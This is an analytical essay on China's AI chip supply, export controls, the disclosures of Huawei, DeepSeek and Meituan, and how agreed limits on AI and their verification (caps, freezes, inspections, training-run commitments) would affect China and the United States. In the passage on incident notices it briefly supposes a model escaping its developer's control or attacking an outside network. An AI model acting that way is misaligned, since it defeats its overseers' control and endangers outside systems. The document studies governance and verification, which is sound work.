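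Few H200s arrived at first. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more Chinese buyers had licenses but deliveries were still negligible. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Beijing also slowed deliveries. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because it had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

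Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A day earlier, the US government had moved to limit sales to foreign data centers that plan to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures without naming any.

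The $2.4 billion in sales is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because it would come to $4,000 each, far below the price of any such chip. Either Nvidia had not booked most of the chips as sales or the count is too high. If the count is roughly right, Beijing was holding back about two-thirds as much compute as Huawei will make all year, since an H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100. China's shortage is therefore partly the government's choice. It wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, and keeping Nvidia out guarantees Huawei customers.

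### What outsiders can already see

How much China gains by hiding a fact about its compute depends first on whether a rival can discover it anyway. Large data centers are the easiest to find. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows the construction of Huawei's site through satellite images. Analysts judged that one building was operating because the images showed the blur of turning cooling fans and cars parked outside. They estimated the power supply from the cooling equipment, then used it to estimate the number of chips, which they put at 81,000 H100-equivalents. They learned from a local government announcement that another building was nearly ready. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one way to check compliance with future AI agreements, because analysts cannot rely on company publications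 alone.

CSIS suggests that China might hide clusters by building them at aluminum smelters or beside large dams, where their power use would not stand out. It would also have to hide the cooling equipment. Washington would mainly learn from China's total stock of chips how well its export controls work. As with its warheads, China can keep the exact number of chips secret while outsiders know roughly how many it has.

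Factory yields, the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work, are a better secret. Flaws occur at random, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one. With D flaws per square centimeter and a chip of area A, the expected yield is about e⁻ᴰᴬ. If D were 0.2, an illustrative figure, about 26 percent of chips of 6.65 square centimeters would work, compared with 45 percent of chips of 4 square centimeters. Between 2025 and 2026, Huawei shrank the processor pieces in its Ascend chips from roughly the larger size to the smaller. Epoch AI thinks poor yields at SMIC were the likely reason.

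Outsiders can also learn about China's chips by taking them apart. Analysts who did this with Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and memory from South Korea. But none of this evidence gives an exact yield, which a rival could use. If Washington knew which step of production limited Huawei most, it would know which machine, material or part to restrict next. China therefore has good reason to conceal its supply-chain bottlenecks, which are the nearest equivalent in AI to the location of a missile. But Epoch AI has already publicly identified memory as Huawei's main constraint for now, and expects chip performance to matter more from 2028.

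China's clearest reason for secrecy is its supply of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The paper combines an estimate based on where chips went missing with another based on sellers offering them inside China. Publicly alleged cases account for nearly 300,000 of the total. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips.

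China's own statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI finds the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Publishing the figures put China at a disadvantage, because American investigators can use the mismatch too. A Chinese company that admitted owning such chips could lose its suppliers and face American sanctions, and a thorough inspection of its data center would reveal the chips. China's internet regulator has also objected to tracking devices in chips, and in July 2025 it summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chip contained one.

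American cloud providers know the most about how much compute China rents, but none of the four major ones would tell ChinaTalk what share of their capacity served Chinese firms. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (no author given) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The higher number looks like a ceiling, since it depends on how much capacity American labs leave unused. Chinese public bodies have sometimes revealed their own interest through public tenders. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite a Reuters review of tenders that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services.

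Before November 2026, renting was mostly legal, so Chinese companies had little need to hide it. The new rule gives them more reason to hide it, and gives cloud companies that want both Chinese customers and American chips a reason to keep quiet too. Washington could learn far more about this part of China's compute by questioning the cloud companies than by persuading Beijing to disclose it.

A rival that knew the size of China's stockpiles could calculate when they would run out. After that, the controls would hurt more and China would have less bargaining power. The British Admiralty had a similar fear, that inspectors would discover how little it had. In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that Huawei would use up its store of TSMC processors within nine months, and Epoch AI now expects the foreign memory to be gone this year. Both are estimates, and China benefits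 if Washington overestimates what is left. Proving that it had a very large stockpile would not help China, though, because it would give American officials a reason to enforce the controls more strictly.

Training efficiency, or how much ability a company gets from a given amount of compute, is harder to observe. Moonshot published the design of its Kimi K3 model but not how much text it used in training. Cunningham assumed that K3 was trained on as much text as another Chinese model and estimated that the main training run took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about a quarter of the 10²⁶ operations that American regulators once used as a reporting threshold. Any error in the assumed amount of text would change the estimate in proportion.

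Showing efficiency brings a company fame and suggests that chip controls do not work, but American firms can copy the methods and run them on several times as many chips. Chinese companies have mostly accepted this drawback and published their methods along with their models.

### Scarcity and success in Washington

China has trouble deciding how strong to look because Americans use both its scarcity and its success to argue for export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites Huawei's weakness as a reason to keep the controls. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Dodge and Hochberg believe that China wants AI arms control partly because it is behind in hardware, and they conclude that Washington should deny China chips, software and cloud services as broadly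 as possible.

Chips differ from the earlier example on denial because controls do the most damage to a country that cannot make substitutes. Admitting a shortage would show Washington that the controls are working, so China has reason to look strong.

Looking strong has helped China at least once. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, spent months arguing that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. That argument is more persuasive the better Huawei's chips look, and Trump allowed the H200 sales. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly says that DeepSeek's models showed Chinese firms could develop advanced AI despite the controls, and that the controls have cost American, European and Asian suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

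But the same success can lead Washington to restrict the machines that make the chips. The United States has repeatedly added chipmaking equipment to its control lists, and Epoch AI expects limits on advanced machines to hold SMIC back until at least the end of the decade. If Huawei's output rose sharply, American officials would have less reason to block Nvidia's sales, but they would also have a stronger case for cutting off Huawei's suppliers. China would gain most by proving that its chips work while concealing how many it can make and which foreign parts and machines it needs to make them.

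### What Chinese companies disclose

Huawei's conduct fits that description fairly well. In September 2025 it published a plan for its AI chips through 2028, according to Particle's *Huawei Details Mega-Scale AI Clusters, In‑House HBM and a Multi‑Year Ascend Roadmap*. The Ascend 950PR was due in early 2026, the 950DT at the end of that year, the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028. Huawei gave the capacity and speed of the 950's memory and announced systems that would link 8,192 chips and later 15,488. It did not say who would manufacture the chips or what the yields would be.

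Huawei met the first of these dates, with the 950PR in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. It still announces plans years ahead, including a method of stacking processor layers that will not reach its AI chips until 2030. This contradicts CSIS's prediction that China would hide major advances until they were complete and that Washington might learn of them one or two years late. However, Huawei does not publish how fast data moves across its largest systems, so outsiders can't tell how well thousands of its chips work together.

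The plan also exposed Huawei's weakness. Epoch AI used the company's own specifications to calculate that Nvidia's advantage per chip would grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times within a year. Huawei may have accepted this because it was mainly addressing Chinese customers, who need to know what they can buy before they rewrite their software for it. *Huawei Connect 2025*, an account of the event by the market research firm Forrester, describes a full range of servers and storage with expected dates, much like any company's product launch. The roadmap alone does not show that the Chinese government was sending Washington a message. In Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive claimed that year that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions. That is closer to such a message, though it too could help sell chips.

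DeepSeek's most famous disclosure was the cost of the final training run for its V3 model. In a technical report in December 2024, it wrote that the run had used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 slowed down for sale in China, for about 2.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that came to $5.6 million. The report stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers missed the qualification, and when DeepSeek released its R1 model the following month, Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day.

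The figure was probably honest but easy to misread. Cunningham estimates that the final run may take a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a model, which would put the full computing cost of V3 at $28 million or more, before salaries. DeepSeek had shown that it used chips efficiently, which impressed investors and made the controls look weak, but it did not say how many chips it owned.

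DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was not money but the embargo on advanced chips. The complaint is awkward for a government that wants to show that export controls have failed, but it may help DeepSeek get scarce Chinese chips, and it excuses a lag behind American rivals.

In July 2026 Liang answered investors' questions in private for about four hours, and a transcript spread online. He reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to some 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. Cunningham finds that ratio reasonable for running models but much too favorable to Huawei for training them. The allocation would equal roughly 10,000 H100s, while xAI, an American developer, had about 660,000 at the end of 2025. DeepSeek also uses Nvidia chips, so its total supply was larger. Bloomberg reported that Liang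 was frustrated by the leak and that the company paused its next fundraising round. He may have objected only to losing the confidentiality he had promised investors or expected from them, so the episode is weak evidence that DeepSeek was hiding its shortage from Washington.

DeepSeek has been vague about how it uses Huawei chips. It said in April that it had optimized its V4 model for them, and Reuters later reported that the chips had done some of the training. Huawei did not specify which part. This matters because running a model many times to improve its answers is much easier on these chips than the initial training. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek had earlier tried to train another model, R2, on Huawei hardware and returned to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete a run. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes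 a one-gigawatt project that would test whether Huawei can supply chips at very large scale.

In June 2026 Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without having to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Meituan did not name the chips, but it complained that they had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. Cunningham therefore ruled out Huawei's newer chips and concluded that Meituan had probably used the older Ascend 910B or something similar. He calculated that the run would have taken about 33 days if the chips spent 30 percent of their capacity on useful work.

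Meituan omitted the facts needed to test his estimate: how long the run took, how much of the chips' capacity it used and how often they failed. Those omissions protect Meituan from embarrassment as well as from rivals. They also leave Washington with proof that China can train a large model on its own chips, but no reliable measure of how much hardware that takes.

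## Would China gain or lose from agreed limits on AI?

Whether China would gain from an agreement to limit AI depends mostly on what the agreement limits. An equal cap on the size of training runs could hurt the United States more than China. A freeze on both countries' computing power would preserve China's shortage, but could still benefit China if the gap would otherwise have grown. Several American politicians and analysts think limits would favor China, while Chinese state media say they would favor the United States.

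### Why a state that is behind might want limits

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, say China has two reasons to want arms control for AI. The first is that it intends to cheat. They argue that American law would bind American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. The second is that China is behind in models and hardware, so it would gain from "slowing everyone else down" while it tried to speed up.

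They support the charge of cheating with German violations of the Versailles treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements, but offer no evidence that China plans to break an AI agreement. Their other reason doesn't depend on cheating, since a limit that both sides obey can still require the side with more to limit to give up more.

A state that is behind may also want the warning that an agreement provides. Daley considers a deal under which both countries would declare large training runs but remain free to carry them out. He calls this a weaker bargain than a limit on AI's capabilities, but a country that feared falling behind for good would still have reason to welcome it, and the leading country would have reason to refuse. The warning would have to come before training ended, because the owner of a finished model can quickly copy it.

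China could not answer a warning by matching the American run, because it has far fewer chips. It could speed up its own work, ask for talks or threaten to interfere. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the most dangerous response, a first strike by a government that expects the United States to gain lasting dominance through AI, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest are not sure such dominance is possible, but fear of it could be enough to prompt an attack. Limits that made a sudden American breakthrough less likely would therefore make both countries safer. A warning without limits might make them less safe, because a frightened government would know how long it had left to act.

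Patell and Guest suggest that Washington could reassure its rivals, for example by promising to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. But they say rivals might not believe such a promise, because the gains from breaking it could be enormous and later American leaders might have different aims. Western scholars raise much the same objection to China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, so Beijing could not easily dismiss American promises on those grounds.

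If both countries had to reveal their research, China might learn more than the United States, because its labs are behind. Anthropic argues that a lack of compute holds Chinese labs back, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and copying American models on a large scale. Anthropic competes with those labs, so it has an interest in saying this. If Anthropic is right, open research would give Chinese labs much of what they now have to extract from American models. American labs would learn less in return, because Chinese developers already publish many of their methods.

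### Why Chinese commentators suspect a trap

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He said a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He also wanted the United States to keep refusing China advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and to act against smugglers and against Chinese firms that use foreign data centers remotely (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

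Chinese state media focused on the chips. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI development (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). In the same newspaper, Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. China Daily compared the proposal to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

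These objections are somewhat persuasive against Amodei's proposal, because China would have to slow down while Washington still refused to sell it chips. They are less persuasive against a treaty whose terms China had helped write. China Daily itself said the two countries should cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone.

The wider Chinese fear is a freeze like the nuclear test ban. A ban on large training runs could similarly come after American companies had trained the models they most wanted. The choice of what to count also matters, because a limit on operations favors the country with better algorithms, while a limit on the number of chips favors the one with faster chips. A country that joined after others had settled such details would have good reason to be suspicious.

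### Ten units against two

Suppose the leader has 10 units of computing power and the follower has 2, which is close to the lower estimates of the actual gap. The table compares four possible agreements.

| Terms | What the leader gives up | What the follower gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No training run may use more than 2 units | Runs of between 2 and 10 units | Nothing now, but larger runs later |
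| Both totals stay where they are | All growth beyond 10 | All growth beyond 2 |
| Both totals fall by half | 5 units | 1 unit |
| Each side declares large runs, with no limits | Secrecy about its largest runs | The same, if its runs are large enough to count |

None of these agreements immediately narrows the five-to-one gap in total compute. The cap comes closest to treating the two countries as equals, because neither can do a training run larger than 2 units. But the leader can still do five 2-unit runs at once, or do one and use the other 8 units for experiments and customers, while the follower has nothing left after one.

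The cap might not restrict the leader. If a final training run takes a fifth of a developer's compute, as Cunningham estimates it may, the leader's would use 2 units and the follower's 0.4, so a cap of 2 would restrict neither. A cap of 0.4 would cut the leader's largest run by four-fifths and leave the follower's unchanged. The level of the cap therefore matters more to China than whether it is the same for both.

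The effect of a freeze depends on what would have happened without one. If the leader would have doubled its compute from 10 units to 20 in a year while the follower went from 2 to 3, the gap would have widened to almost seven to one. Under a freeze, the leader would give up 10 units of growth and the follower only 1. If over a longer period the leader would have reached 16 and the follower 8, each would give up 6 units, but the follower would also lose its chance to narrow the gap to two to one.

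Huawei makes a small fraction as many AI chips as Nvidia, so a freeze lasting a few years would probably improve China's relative position. If China expects its chip industry to catch up in the 2030s, it would not expect to gain from a permanent freeze. Chinese officials who remember the test ban may also doubt that a temporary freeze would end on time.

Halving both totals would take five times as many units from the leader as from the follower. But if a competitive model needed 1.5 units, only the leader could still train one. Under the rule China favors for nuclear weapons, the leader would go down to 5 units before the follower gave up anything.

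Under a declaration rule, the result depends on which runs count as large. If the rule covers runs of more than 3 units, only the leader ever has to declare one, but if it covers runs of more than 1 unit, both may have to. The same is true of real thresholds. Released Chinese models apparently still fall short of 10²⁶ training operations, so a rule that began there would not yet have required their developers to declare anything. China would get warning of American runs in exchange for a promise to declare its own once they pass the threshold.

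### What better algorithms change

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a 2-unit training run would match today's 6-unit run in one year and today's 10-unit run in about a year and a half.

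Under the equal cap, the follower could therefore train a model as good as the leader's best original one within 18 months without buying any chips. The leader's permitted runs would improve too, and the two countries would stay level if they had the same algorithms. But the leader can use its spare 8 units to look for better algorithms. Suppose its algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the follower's become twice as efficient. After two years, the leader's 2-unit run is equivalent to 18 units at the original efficiency, and the follower's to 8. The follower would then gain from an agreement that also required both sides to share their research.

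If both totals were frozen and both sides used the same algorithms, the ratio would stay at five to one, but better algorithms would still take the follower past the leader's old level after a year and a half. That would be enough if the follower wanted a particular ability, such as finding flaws in software, but not if it wanted to match the leader. Better algorithms would also make up for a 50 percent cut within eight months.

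They would weaken declaration the most. If the rule covered only runs of more than 3 units, then after about 13 months the leader could do the work of its original 10-unit run without declaring anything. Lowering the threshold to 1 unit after the first year would preserve the warning, but the follower would then have to declare its own large runs as well. Daley also notes that some models gain new abilities by using more compute to answer each question, without any new training. The country with more chips could do more of this, and its rival would get no warning.

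### What the proposed treaties ask

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. They think it would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. Their draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations anywhere in the world and require approval for runs of more than 10²². DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit, and Cunningham's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3 is 24 times. Chinese labs, like American ones, would be limited to smaller training runs than they have already done.

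The draft would let both countries keep using existing models, the best of which are American. But Scher and colleagues list giving up the American lead as one of the drawbacks of their plan. American companies could no longer use their much larger supply of chips to train better models.

In return, China would get a say out of proportion to its compute. The United States and China would be the first members of a council that could act only by consensus. Inspectors from both countries would visit the site before any run that needed approval, and either could refuse permission. Developers would have to show officials their code and training data. China would have to open its data centers on the same terms, and its companies could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100s or their equivalent together only in a monitored facility. A country with many smuggled chips might find that hard to accept, but the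 draft aims its controls on chip sales mainly at countries outside the agreement, which would give China a reason to join.

The draft would also restrict research on better algorithms, so that developers could not gradually get around the limits. This would take away the main way a country short of chips can catch up, but it would also keep the leader from using its spare chips to pull ahead.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a different agreement, called Plan A, under which countries would develop AI slowly instead of stopping. It presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026) and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that would let each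 country stop worrying that the other was cutting corners.

Two of the principles in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, open research and comparable capabilities across countries, would help a follower. Another is more awkward for China. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing power that the other had added since signing. Remote switches could make this possible, as could putting the data centers in third countries, for instance American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

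Suppose the agreement in the example let the follower grow from 2 units to 10 while the leader grew from 10 to 20. If the deal collapsed and both sides used their switches, they would be back at 10 and 2. China would lose all the compute it had gained, though not what it had learned. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's authors see about a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Individual authors put the chance of reaching an agreement in the first place at 3 to 15 percent. Friedman objects that the scenario assumes the political change the plan needs. The Chinese government, which already objects to tracking devices in chips, would also have to let Washington hold an off switch for its newest data centers.

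### How long a pause could last

Plan A includes a five-year pause at the level of top human experts. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) how long two rivals could keep such a pause if both continued to add chips. Gan treats the countries as a generic leader and follower, with the leader starting six months ahead. The follower advances by doing its own research, which speeds up as its compute grows, and by learning from the leader, which closes about a tenth of the gap each month.

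A leader that stopped alone would stay ahead for 12 months, twice its original lead, because the follower has less to learn as it gets closer. If both stopped, the gap would stay the same, but a country that cheated later would have more chips to do it with. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that began cheating on the first day would need 12 months to reach the paused leader, but one that began after two years would need only 5.74 months. The longer both countries complied, the less time the leader would have to discover any later cheating and respond.

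Gan then calculates how much monitoring would deter cheating. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if they race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the rival does not respond in time. If the rival finds out in time, it also ends its pause and the race resumes. Cheating therefore has no advantage once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors need to find cheating faster to keep the chance that high, so monitoring costs more. Neither country will accept a monitoring cost above the 1.5 it gains by avoiding the race.

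At Gan's assumed cost, monitoring becomes too expensive when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, about 19 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the two countries would never agree to a pause. If both also carried out the same safety research and let each other verify it, the pause could last about 25 months. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these figures do not predict how long a real treaty would last.

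In this model, China's shortage of chips makes a pause easier to keep, because a follower that depends mainly on learning from the leader takes a long time to overtake it. A follower that had as much compute as the leader and relied on its own research would catch up in 4.4 months, and in that case no pause could begin at Gan's baseline cost. If China built up its compute before agreeing to limits, as it did with its nuclear forces, the United States might not accept a pause because it would have too little time to respond to cheating.

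The model also supports the Chinese complaint about freezes. In the baseline, a race would give each country half of the control over AI. If the leader would instead win 60 percent, the pause could last less than three months. A pause preserves that unequal split, so the follower gains less from it and is more tempted to cheat. Freezing the number of chips as well would keep the catch-up time from shrinking, because only growth in compute shortens it. China therefore has reason to resist the measure that would do most to make a pause last.

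China might gain less from cheating than Dodge and Hochberg suppose. Gan considers a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause while the leader complies. The follower overtakes the leader's paused models, but after restarting, the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first because it has much greater research capacity. Cheating would benefit the follower only if it could use its temporary lead before then.

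The model omits the danger that China's argument about transparency is based on. In the model, monitoring costs money but reveals nothing an enemy could exploit. If inspections also exposed weaknesses, as Coe and Vaynman argue, monitoring would stop being worthwhile for the follower sooner.

### What American reluctance changes

Washington is not offering China an agreement to limit AI. KPBS reported that President Trump called efforts to make his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead. According to Qi, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important to stay ahead.

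Gan's model partly supports Johnson. In the model, the United States would lose its lead within a year if it paused and China did not. A joint pause would preserve the lead as long as both sides kept to it, so the model doesn't provide the same reason to refuse one. American leaders also have reasons to refuse limits that do not involve China, including the interests of their own AI companies. Their refusal therefore doesn't prove that they expect to lose more from limits than China would.

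American reluctance lets China support limits in general terms at little risk. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded to Amodei's essay by saying that confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve no one's interest. Beijing can say this without revealing whether it would accept a cap, a freeze or American inspectors. It also has an easy reason to refuse any particular proposal, since even the best-known American supporter of a slowdown wants to keep denying China chips.

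It also changes the alternative that China has to compare any agreement with. If the United States would otherwise keep building data centers as fast as it can, a freeze at five to one is better for China than it would be if both countries were going to slow down anyway. Chinese officials could not argue this openly without being pessimistic about their own chip industry, which would contradict their claim that American export controls have failed.

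The export controls would probably be the hardest part of any bargain. If they stayed in place, American inspectors could find out which parts and machines China lacked while Washington was still free to withhold them. China would therefore have good reason to demand an end to the controls before it agreed to inspections. Dodge and Hochberg would reject that exchange because they want to keep those supplies from China.

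## Which kinds of disclosure would cost China most, and which least?

China would probably lose most by giving the United States a full list of its AI chips. It would lose least from policy statements and from test results on models it has already published. How much it would lose depends partly on how intrusive a disclosure is, but also on whether Washington already has the information and whether it could use it against China.

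Harack, Trager and colleagues make a similar point about checks on agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report. They think the harm depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond whether a state is complying, and what rivals can find out on their own. If foreign spies had already learned everything an inspector could see, the inspection would reveal nothing new.

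The table lists eight disclosures from least to most intrusive. The last column is a rough judgment of which country would give up more if both made the same disclosure.

| Disclosure | What Washington can already learn | What it would learn in addition | Who gives up more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statements | Laws, speeches, published plans | Stated aims, which it cannot check | Neither |
| Notice of serious incidents | Incidents that cross borders or reach the press | Failures inside Chinese labs | Unclear |
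| Shared testing methods | Published tests | How Chinese testers look for dangers | Whoever has better tests |
| Results on released models | Almost everything, if the weights are public | Results of China's own tests | United States |
| Results on unreleased models | Very little | Whether labs are holding back stronger models | Probably United States |
| Notice of large training runs | Where the largest data centers are | When a run will start and its rough size | United States at first |
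| Chip inventories | A wide range for the total | The number, type and origin of the chips | China |
| Data center inspections | Buildings, cooling, power supply | Hardware, connections, signs of failure | China |

### Statements, incidents and tests

Policy statements harm a government only when it changes course, as with Fu Cong's 2020 assurance about the size of China's nuclear forces.

The two governments are now setting up a channel for notices of serious AI incidents. A notice might describe a model that escaped its developer's control or attacked an outside network. It could expose a weakness that others might exploit before the developer fixed it, so a government would have reason to say what happened but not how. American companies run the most capable models and so may have more incidents to report. But the American press would uncover some of those anyway, so a Chinese notice might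 contain more new information. Neither country could tell whether the other was reporting everything. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify an agreement on detecting AI emergencies today, and that "maybe" they could after five years of serious effort.

Shared testing methods have a precedent in nuclear arms control. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and trying out monitoring techniques that later went into the nuclear test ban's verification system. Scientists could do this work before their governments agreed on limits. A developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it, so Harack and colleagues advise states to keep part of their tests secret. Two countries could, for instance, agree on how to set up a hacking test without exchanging the actual tasks. China would then reveal little more than which dangers it worries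 about.

China would lose almost nothing by disclosing test results for models whose weights are public, because CAISI and its British counterpart already test those models without asking. Chinese developers might gain, since they could dispute a foreign result or show how the model behaves with their own safeguards. Testing American models is harder for China because American companies keep the weights of their best models private. China would therefore probably learn more than the United States from a mutual exchange. That advantage would shrink if more Chinese companies followed Alibaba in keeping their best models closed.

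Disclosing test results on unreleased models would give outsiders information they cannot get themselves. If a Chinese lab had a model much better than any it had published, the result could prompt Washington to tighten its controls. If it had nothing in reserve, Washington would learn that the published models were the best China could do. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview shows that American labs hold back strong models, so on present evidence the United States would give up more by disclosing such results. However, a poor Chinese result would not prove that China was far behind.

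A lab can let outsiders test a private model without handing it over. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a security feature called confidential computing, in which two parties feed encrypted data to a program they have both approved and see only its output. This keeps the test questions secret from the developer and the model secret from the testers. The paper, a working draft without formal peer review, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tried the method with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

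### Training runs, chips and data centers

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, outlines a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a very capable model. Companies that rent out large amounts of compute would check for this notice before letting the developer begin. The notice would provide new information, because a satellite can show that a data center exists but not that its owner is about to start a particular training run.

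If the rule covered training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, nearly all the early notices would come from American developers, so the first Chinese notice would reveal more than any of them. It would show Washington that a Chinese developer had gathered enough chips for such a run, and officials would want to know where the developer got them.

Baker and colleagues consider a list of who owns the chips less sensitive than a record of what the chips did, because the record would include models, data and code that a competitor could copy. They add that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This ranking makes sense for a company worried about theft, but much less for China, because Chinese labs already publish many of their models, while an exact chip count would show American officials how well their export controls work and what to restrict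 next.

An American list would be less useful to Beijing, because China does not supply the United States with advanced AI chips and so cannot cut them off. Much of the information is also already public. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million can be attributed only to China as a whole. A Chinese list of each chip's type and origin would fill that gap and expose the smuggled ones.

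Armed forces also have reason to object because they don't want a rival to know where all their chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest using sealed, monitored hardware whose exact location the monitors could not determine. This would make an attack harder to plan, but it would not hide how few chips China had.

They think it "exceedingly unlikely" that an inspector's visit to a data center would reveal highly sensitive information, even though the inspector would see its layout, its hardware and how the machines connect. But for a country short of chips, the hardware is sensitive. An inspector could read the serial numbers on smuggled Nvidia chips, which might help prosecutors identify the seller, or notice how many Huawei machines were out of service.

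Even so, one visit to a site that satellites have already found could harm China less than a national inventory. For example, confirming Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger would reveal little about the country's total. Inspecting every site would combine the drawbacks of both. The United States would bear more of the expense and disruption, since it has far more chips to inspect. Harack and colleagues say inspectors could not repeatedly examine millions of chips, so they propose limiting visits to an initial check, follow-ups after repairs or suspicions, and random samples. They also advise governments to keep AI data centers away from military sites, so that inspectors see less that is unrelated to AI.

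### How to check one training run

Daley thinks monitors must be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else they could learn, an ability he calls "filterability". He thinks a promise that inspectors will ignore other secrets is not enough, and that the inspected country should be able to confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on.

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six operations per parameter used, for each token (a fragment of text) in training. A model that uses 200 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a quarter of the limit. The developer could announce its parameter and token counts, but both are trade secrets and either figure could be false.

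Harack and colleagues describe a way to check the claim without publishing the numbers. Combined with the joint monitoring body that Daley proposes, it would work roughly like this:

1. The developer tells the monitoring body which chips will do the run and when.
2. During training, security features in the chips, or devices on the network cables, produce "commitments" to the code, data and successive versions of the model. A commitment is a short string computed from a file. It does not reveal the file, but if the developer later substitutes a different one, the strings will not match.
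3. The two governments build and guard a neutral data center where neither can read the other's files. The developer sends its encrypted records there, and the center checks them against the commitments.
4. A program that both governments have examined repeats randomly chosen pieces of the training and counts the operations.
5. The center releases only the word "pass" or "fail".

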